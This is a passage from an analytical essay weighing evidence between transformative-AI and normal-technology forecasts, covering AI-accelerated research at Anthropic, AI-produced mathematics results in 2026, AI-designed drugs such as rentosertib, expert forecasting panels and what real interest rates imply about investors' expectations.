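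The earlier grade of 65% and the new five-month lead could both be right, because the grade combined many numerical predictions, while the new estimate covers only AI's effect on the pace of research at one company. If they are, AI began to speed up research at a lower level of general progress than the scenario assumed.

The estimate surprised its authors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

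When both forecasts make a result improbable, even a small chance of a mistaken measurement can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a real speed-up of this size had a 4% chance under the transformative-AI forecast and a 1% chance under the normal-technology forecast. With a perfect measurement, the likelihood ratio would be 4. If there were also a 5% chance of getting such a reading by mistake under either forecast, the ratio would be about 9 to 6, or 1.5. A similar finding by a different team at a second company would be more useful than another analysis of Anthropic's published figures, because it would make a mistake much less likely and bring the ratio closer to 4.

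### Lossy self-improvement

An acceleration caused by AI could still fade. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps build better AI but expects friction to erase a growing share of the gains. He expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive.

One source of friction is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best human researchers make many improvements work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of models, attracted great enthusiasm but never changed Lambert's job as a researcher.

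Adding more AI workers also has diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Company leaders also have to divide scarce chips among competing projects. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but thinks better models will never remove it.

As an example of losing force, suppose the first generation of AI researchers adds 50 percentage points to the speed of research, and each later generation adds 60% as much as the one before. The additions are 50 points, 30, 18 and so on. Research never exceeds 2.25 times its original speed, however many generations follow. There would be no such ceiling if each generation added more than the one before. Whether it does is the same basic question as whether *r* exceeds 1 in the growth models above.

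Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. It argues that AI now does this work very well, so each person can steer far more research than before, even if AI never learns to choose directions. Anthropic also thinks judgement may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. The rise from 51% to 64% on researchers' wrong turns gives this some support, but the 20% result on their good decisions shows that AI still had far to go in April.

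METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lambert's essay predates that assessment. A doubling of speed does not refute the essay, because the example above allows for a slightly larger speedup.

A repeat of METR's assessment in November 2027 could distinguish the two views. If the AI-caused part of the acceleration doubles every six months, Anthropic's progress will then be about 3.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. On Lambert's account, the figure should be close to today's 1.7 or modestly above it, despite much better models. If the margins of error are as wide as METR's were this year, the ranges around the two figures would barely overlap.

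## AI's share of results in mathematics and science

Faster research at AI companies will matter to the rest of the world mainly if AI also makes discoveries in other fields. In 2026 it made them on a large scale in mathematics, where proofs don't require laboratory work. There is much less evidence of AI discoveries in fields that depend on experiments, such as medicine and materials science, which matter more for economic growth.

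### What to count

"AI's share of research output" can mean the share of papers that AI helped to write, the share of results whose main idea came from AI, or the second share weighted by importance. These measures can differ widely. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in a year. AI polishes the English in 60 of them and supplies the main idea in five, one of which is as important as the other 99 papers combined. AI's share is then 60% by the first measure, 5% by the second and about 52% by the third.

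Researchers estimate how much text AI has written or edited from the frequency of words that language models overuse. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) found that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that AI had modified about 22% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts by September 2024. The shares are probably much higher now. But even a share of 100% would not help to choose between the forecasts, because researchers can use AI to edit papers whose ideas are their own, and both camps expect people to use good writing tools.

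The number of papers is no better a measure. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August analysis, reports that mathematicians submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the field's main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January. AI clearly helped produce more papers, but nobody knows how many contain a worthwhile discovery.

To count ideas, someone has to judge whether AI produced a paper's central argument, one necessary step, or only supporting work such as code. Most of these judgements rely on the authors' own accounts. Lists of solved problems can also mislead. On Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that people had solved some of these problems years earlier, and their status changed only because someone had found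 or checked the old proof.

A single release can support very different headlines. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-written papers on open problems from most areas of mathematics. The figures below come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), with percentages converted to numbers. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
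| Papers | 722 |
| Problems the papers address | 372 |
| Problems fully solved | About 234 |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | About 156 |
| Problems on a list of the 500 most important | 90 |

Companies often don't report how many attempts they made. OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. If one attempt in eleven succeeds, as in October, each result costs eleven times as much as an attempt.

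Companies can't hide their systems' failures in tests run by outsiders. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes one such test, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten problems. Seven of the problems received a passing answer from at least one system, though any single system may have passed on fewer.

Weighting by importance requires a ranking, and the ranking can be biased. The list of 500 in the table is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which language models, some of them from OpenAI, compared problems in pairs. AI therefore helped to judge the importance of problems that AI then solved. If models overrate the kinds of problem they are good at, AI's weighted share will be too high. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not a consensus of experts.

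### The 2026 count in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) uses a better ranking, based on how often papers mention each open problem. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the record and at least 68 times the average.

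Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the analysis's figures for the top 300 problems. Of the 95 resolved in 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven. AI therefore contributed to 93% of these results. The share whose main idea came from AI must be lower, since the 88 include joint work.

According to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This counts against the idea, which some mathematicians had suspected, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight.

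The count still favours AI because companies aim their systems at famous problems, which attract attention when solved. AI's share of less famous mathematics may be lower. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 on the list would last about 13 months, so a slower count in 2028 might mean only that the hardest problems were left.

### What people contributed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades mathematicians did not know whether the equations could break down and give infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI used thousands of AI agents, according to *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) puts the figures at about 10,000 agents and 88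 hours. The outside force makes the problem easier, and *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) calls it a controversial loophole, though the proof still seems eligible for the $1 million prize.

The human contribution to this result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing similar breakdowns with rougher forces. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that solutions to the equations can blow up without an outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity,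 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

The record of AI's contribution is clearer for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total length, as when joining a group of towns with the least cable. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, presents a method that runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods either made random choices or took very slightly longer. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls finding such a method a huge open problem and quotes the three researchers, who write that AI generated all the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

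The most famous result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is harder to classify. The hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and it states that all the relevant zeros lie on the centre line of a certain strip. In October OpenAI's model proved that a quarter of the strip contains none of these zeros. The mathematician Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined that anyone could prove this without proving the whole hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis. Because a specialist took part, this proof is weaker evidence of independent discovery by AI than the spanning-tree algorithm, although the theorem is far more important.

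Even when AI works alone, it uses human ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite technique that involves replacing one geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He was stunned to find it in two of the October solutions, to problems with nothing obvious in common (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). But mathematicians also reuse each other's techniques, and they normally credit whoever notices that an old one fits a new problem.

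### Has the shared forecast already failed?

In their joint Asterisk essay, both camps wrote that AIs in early 2029 "will not be able to independently discover new science", but they did not define "independently". A reasonable test is whether AI produces the main idea without an expert steering it towards the answer. The test should allow AI to build on earlier human work, as every scientist does. It should also allow a person to choose the problem, since a doctoral student who solves a problem set by a supervisor has still made a discovery.

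The spanning-tree algorithm passes this test, by its authors' account. Many of the October results probably do too, since OpenAI's usual procedure used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time per result, which leaves little room for expert guidance. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. *Q* cites another case, in which an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. *Q* also warns that a simple prompt can hide expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem or checking the answer.

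A stricter test would require people to understand the result. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that almost nobody had understood any of the October proofs when OpenAI released them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked for years towards one of the theorems and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the real product of mathematics is understanding, and gives the example of a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once the right preliminary ideas were in place. If the value lies in such ideas, counting theorems will exaggerate AI's contribution.

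That is a good objection to using the count as a measure of progress, but the forecast has failed for mathematics anyway, more than two years before its date. Mathematicians credit a theorem from the day someone proves it, however badly the proof is written, and Khanna, Putterman and Song understood their algorithm well enough to simplify it. The forecast could still hold for the natural sciences, where most discoveries need experiments that people set up and run.

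Suppose *AI 2027* had given independent discovery by early 2029 a 30% chance, and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 10%. If such a discovery then occurred, contrary to the forecast they share, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a reader who began at even odds would move to 75% for the transformative-AI forecast. That may be too large a change, because mathematics is the field in which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives the least reason to expect slow progress. They argue that AI must learn many skills through use in real organisations, but a model can practise mathematics against a proof checker without such use.

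### Why other fields may differ

If AI succeeds in mathematics because computers can check proofs easily, it should also do well in other fields where results are easy to check. Software security is one such field, because a tester can run an attack and see whether it works. *Q* reports that the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to 5 August. AI found at least 18 of the 39.

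The effects outside the field have been smaller. Disclosed vulnerabilities across all software rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after disclosure, so this gap may close.

Ease of checking does not fully explain where progress has accelerated. The August analysis found no clear acceleration in seven measures that anyone can check, such as how well chess programs play and how fast small AI models train. AI companies may be keeping their best methods secret, or may have spent less on these tasks than on finding vulnerabilities.

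Findings of "no acceleration" can also go out of date quickly. One of the seven measures was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Six human improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that by late November OpenAI had an AI-generated proof that the true value is exactly 2.25. That reduction was about 50 times as large as the six earlier ones combined.

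None of this has changed the economy much yet. The exponent concerns tables of unlimited size, so it does not by itself make existing software faster. The new spanning-tree method saves at most a small constant factor over older ones on any network that could exist. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do many new things with them, some practical. AI could do that work too, which would bring practical uses sooner. Even so, AI has answered many of a field's most famous questions with almost no immediate effect on anyone outside it.

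### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs with no known cause), shows how long the path from invention to use can be. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Feng Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that going from the search for a target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, from about mid-2019 to early 2021.

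Trials have taken much longer. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Zuojun Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works.

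On 9 September 2026 the first patient in a larger Phase 3 trial received a dose. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Approval would then come between late 2029 and late 2030, ten or eleven years after the work began.

The search and design took about a seventh of that time. Even if AI had done them instantly, patients would still have had to wait about nine years. If ordinary methods would have taken, say, five years to find a candidate, AI shortened the whole process by about a quarter. That is a large gain for one drug, but far from a dramatic change in the pace of medicine. It illustrates the bottleneck described in the section on growth models.

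Much more capable AI might shorten the trials too, by choosing patients better or predicting side effects. It might also design drugs that fail less often, which would help more than speeding up the work. But a trial that measures a year of change in lung function must last at least a year.

Rentosertib also came from the AI systems of 2019 to 2021. If a drug that AI designs in 2027 takes as long to develop, it will reach patients in the second half of the 2030s. Approval of rentosertib in 2030 would therefore show that AI-designed drugs can work, but not how much today's systems can do. We would learn even less from a failure, because many drugs fail in Phase 3 regardless of how they were discovered.

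### Counts of drugs, materials and patents

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered human trials by the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% of those that completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, succeeded, well above the historical average. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% succeeded, roughly the usual rate. On these early figures, AI was better at designing safe molecules than at identifying which biological targets matter for a disease.

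The Phase 2 success rate was based on about ten drugs, so its margin of error was about 30 percentage points either way. With 100 drugs, the margin would be about 10 points, enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one.

Counts of new materials are even easier to inflate than counts of theorems. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) used AI to predict 381,000 new stable crystals. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A predicted material is only a candidate for a discovery, because someone still has to make it and find a use for it.

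Patent records cannot be used to measure AI's share. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. Every valid US patent must therefore name a person, and applicants have a reason to describe AI as a tool even if it supplied the main idea. A patent office could ask applicants how they used AI without changing who owns the invention, but it would have to rely on their honesty.

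### Patterns that would favour either forecast by 2030

Some of the most visible measures will do little to separate the two forecasts. Under both, most drugs that regulators approve in 2030 will be ones that researchers found before 2022, and the number of AI-designed candidates should rise sharply. The table gives rough expectations for measures that could respond sooner to advances in AI. The expectations are judgements, since neither camp has published figures for these measures.

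| Measure at the end of 2030 | Normal-technology forecast | Transformative-AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Success of AI-designed drugs in Phase 2 | 40–50% | Above 60% |
| Time from candidate drug to Phase 3 (5.6 years for rentosertib) | Four years or more | Less than three years for many drugs |
| AI-predicted materials in commercial products | A few, in specialised uses | Many, across several industries |
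| Important experimental results whose main idea came from AI | A minority, with the total number rising modestly | A majority in several fields, with the total number rising several times over |

The last row would be the most informative because it combines AI's share with the pace of the whole field, and either can change without the other, as in AI companies' own research. To measure both, scientists in each field could list its 100 most important open questions now, before anyone knows which ones AI will answer. Outside laboratories would then have to confirm the answers.

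Suppose the chance of such a jump in at least two laboratory sciences by the end of 2030 is 30% under the transformative-AI forecast and 3% under the normal-technology forecast. If the jump happened, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a reader who began at even odds would move to about 91% for the transformative-AI forecast. If it did not, the ratio would be about 0.72, and the same reader would move only to 42%. The absence of a jump would be weak evidence because even very capable AI that arrived in 2029 would have had little time to finish its experiments.

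## Expert panels and market prices

Many of the observations that could decide between the two forecasts will not be available before 2030. Until then, surveys show what informed people expect, and bond prices show what investors expect when their own money is at stake. The weight each deserves depends on how well these people have predicted AI so far.

### What economists expect from rapid AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those who did not. Reweighting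 the economists' responses by experience and region barely changed the results.

Respondents estimated which of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it for that work.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts research that takes years to months or days |
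| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance engineers |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The respondents then forecast the US economy, first using their own view of AI and then assuming that the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Growth rates are yearly averages for 2025–29 and 2045–49, and labour force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

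| | Recent level | 2030 | 2030 with rapid AI | 2050 | 2050 with rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | About 59% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The median economist expects annual growth of 3.5%, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%, even 15 years or more after AI has overtaken people at most mental and physical work. The US economy grew faster than that between 1951 and 1973, at about 4.1% a year. The AI specialists' median forecast was 5.3%, but no group came near the 20% or 30% that some growth models predict.

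The 2030 figure of 3.3% is weaker evidence because it averages growth over the years before the scenario's deadline. AI that reached the rapid level in late 2030 could not have raised growth in 2027.

In one respect these economists are more conservative than Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that strong AGI arriving within a decade would not be a normal technology. The rapid scenario comes close to strong AGI, yet the median economist expects it to have historically familiar effects. The economists most often cited as reasons slow and uneven adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical data shown beside each survey question.

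The expected fall in participation is larger by historical standards. Participation falls by 7 points by 2050 in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one. The 4.2-point difference is roughly 10 million people whom AI would push out of the labour force. The economists' 80% range for 2050 is 45.5% to 61%, and the lower end would be far outside the historical range for the United States.

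### What ordinary growth in 2030 would leave open

If these economists are right, growth figures are weak evidence of how capable AI has become. Their growth forecasts for 2025–29 centre on roughly 2.4% without rapid AI and 3.4% with it, with typical spreads of 1.4 and 2.0 points. If both sets of forecasts follow a bell curve, actual growth of 2.5% is about 0.63 times as likely with rapid AI as without it. Someone who started from the economists' 14% probability of rapid AI would then lower it only to about 9%. Growth of 6% would raise it to nearly 60%.

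Ordinary growth in 2030 would therefore count against forecasts that AI will advance rapidly and transform the economy almost at once, but it would not refute rapid progress in AI.

Cunningham compared published growth forecasts and concluded that the forecasters disagree about AI rather than economics. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16% of the variation, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

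Both conclusions can be right, because they cover different people. The highest forecasts in Cunningham's comparison assume that AI takes over much or all of human work. Most economists in the survey think rapid AI would add only about one percentage point to growth, so their views on how likely rapid AI is can hardly affect their growth forecasts. An economist who gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and one who gives it 10% would differ by only 0.3 points in expected growth, compared with 4.5 points if rapid AI added 15. The survey also capped growth at 10% when pooling the answers, although some AI specialists had forecast far more.

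*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the reasoning of the fifth of respondents who expect the most growth by 2030. Many of them think AI will bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh every obstacle. Some doubt that GDP will still be a useful measure, since nobody knows whether statisticians would count an economy in outer space as part of the United States. The economists agreed that AI could add most to GDP through research, but they expect discoveries to take longer to raise output. The mathematical results of 2026 support the economists' view, since they have barely affected the economy so far.

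### How much of the rapid scenario has already happened

Parts of the rapid description came true within a year of the survey. In mathematics, AI has cut work that takes years to days.

Software is at an earlier stage. AI has probably met the slow scenario's condition, since its time horizon has reached 27 hours. The moderate scenario requires AI to complete almost all five-day jobs. If "almost all" means 90% and a working day is eight hours, the 90% time horizon must reach 40 hours. It is now about 3 hours, according to the illustrative reliability curve above. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours around the end of 2027, though freelance clients may be harder to satisfy than METR's automatic checks.

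The rapid scenario also requires AI to surpass paralegals, clerks and customer service agents. That had not happened by November 2026, judging by Epoch AI's tests on its own office work. Robots may take longest, as respondents who departed from the scenario's wording mostly assumed that robots would lag behind AI's mental abilities.

In 2030 AI may therefore far exceed the rapid description in mathematics and fall well short of it in housework. A single overall label would then depend on how much weight judges give to robots. Repeating the survey with separate questions about mental work and robots would test the economists' forecasts more fairly.

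### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAP, a three-year project that makes forecasters easier to hold to account. Narayanan is a co-author. The project's first surveys, in 2025, drew on 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, the panel answers five or six questions, such as what percentage of working hours AI will assist in 2030. Each question has rules for deciding the answer, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes.

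In an early result, the experts' average figure for rapid progress by 2030 was 23%, which the paper describes as a probability. But the question asked what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer as one who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

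Several of the panel's forecasts can already be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of them with what happened. Todd sits on the panel and includes his own mistakes. The table adds the panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
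|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 (experts) | Done in 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, asked in spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
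| Working hours with AI assistance | About 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records the panel's reasons. Optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution to one of the prize problems was a year or a year and a half away. Pessimists cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious on them. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 20 months after the DeepMind head's statement. Some panelists gave low forecasts because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so those forecasts only partly reflect what they expected of AI.

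AI researchers did no better than the panel. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

Forecasters often underestimate AI progress, but not always. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher on three benchmarks than participants in a 2022 tournament had expected, and that superforecasters made the largest errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes another survey, whose median forecasts for 2025 were about right or fairly close on four of five benchmarks and 20 points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills. Forecasters seem to do better over one year, when they can extend a recent trend, than over five.

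Their forecasts of AI use have held up better. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, close to the roughly 20% that the present trend implies. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So far, then, these forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities but not its economic effects. This fits the normal-technology forecast, but the transformative-AI camp also expected it for these years.

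The most optimistic quarter of experts gave a Millennium Prize result by 2030 at least a 50% chance, and the most pessimistic quarter gave it 10% or less, so the result is at least five times as probable on the optimists' view. Correctly forecasting such a result is a good reason to trust the optimists more about what AI will be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to trust them about economic growth, because economists who think rapid AI progress is more likely forecast only slightly higher growth than their colleagues.

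Since 2025, the panel's forecasts have shifted towards larger effects from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 on how AI in 2040 will compare with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity, and another 35% that it will rank higher. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity rose from 38% to 53%.

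The experts still expect very capable AI to take decades. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 if it does arrive before 2100. Together these imply a probability of about 20% by 2039. The experts answered before the autumn's mathematical results, so the next round will show how much such surprises change their minds.

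### The interest-rate test

In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed inferring investors' expectations about AI from real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation). They later developed the idea in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Halperin also co-authored the Karger survey.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. People who expect a catastrophe have little reason to save either, because they may not live to spend the money. Both will save less or borrow more, and borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract the savings that remain. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring wealth or disaster. A standard formula from economics combines the two effects:

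*r = ρ + g/σ + d*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting.
- *g* is the growth they expect in consumption per person.
- *σ* measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another.
- *d* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them.

With impatience of 1%, expected growth of 1.5%, *σ* equal to 1 and no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 2.5%. If people became certain of 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. If they instead expected 1.5% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be 7.5%.

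Suppose investors think there is a probability *p* that a transformation will leave them either very rich or dead before a bond matures in *T* years, making an extra dollar worthless to them. They will then pay only a fraction 1 − *p* of the bond's normal price, which raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in ten-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
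|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

These figures are upper limits. If people became only three times as rich, an extra dollar would still be worth about a third as much as it is now, and a 50% chance of that outcome would raise the ten-year rate by about 4 percentage points.

In late 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year above inflation over ten years and about 2.5% over 30. The US Treasury publishes the current figures every working day. If investors as a whole had thought a transformation by 2035 was as likely as not, the ten-year rate would have been several points higher. A 10% chance is much harder to rule out, because it might add only about a point. The ten-year rate was above 4% in early 2000 for reasons unrelated to AI, so a rise of that size could easily go unnoticed.

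Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. That conclusion is fair if "did not expect" means "did not consider likely", but by the arithmetic above, even a 25% chance would add only about one percentage point to the 30-year rate.

Low rates are also weak evidence about AI's abilities. If investors shared the Karger economists' view, becoming certain of rapid AI would raise the growth they expect by only about one percentage point, and real rates by about the same amount. The test is therefore best at detecting a belief in explosive growth or catastrophe.

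### What else moves bond prices

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for more direct evidence by examining US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, including those on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. By the logic of the interest-rate test, investors became less confident of fast growth or less worried about catastrophe.

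We would expect the opposite if each release had persuaded investors that a transformation was near. But prices respond to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected a better one. There were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news also moved yields in the weeks after each one. The models were much weaker than those of 2026.

A more basic objection is that few traders hold the transformative-AI forecast. Someone who does could bet on higher rates by borrowing and selling long-term bonds, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The bet pays only if other investors come to agree, which may take years, and it is worthless in a catastrophe. If believers control 1% of the money in the market, they cannot move prices far. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument relies on large investors noticing such an opportunity if it is real. That assumption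 is reasonable for most economic news, but these investors may take their view of AI from the same economists who answer surveys. In that case, low rates add little to the evidence from cautious surveys.

Rates can also rise for reasons that fit the normal-technology forecast. When governments borrow more, or companies borrow to build data centres, they compete for savings and push rates up. Fear of AI could even push rates down, if workers who expect to lose their jobs save more.

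Household saving can help distinguish some of these causes. Saving should rise with interest rates if governments and companies want to borrow more, but fall even as rates rise if households expect riches or disaster. A jump of several percentage points in real rates, together with a sharp fall in household saving and no recession to explain it, would be good evidence that the public had come to believe the transformative-AI forecast.

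Share prices are harder to interpret because investors would pay more for AI companies under either forecast, as they did for railway and internet companies. A transformation should also raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of the companies' future profits.

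## Forecasts that fall due from 2027 to 2030

Surveys and bond prices show what large groups of people expect. Some forecasters and companies have also made predictions for specific dates, most of them between 2027 and 2030. A prediction is a better test if outsiders can check whether it came true.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

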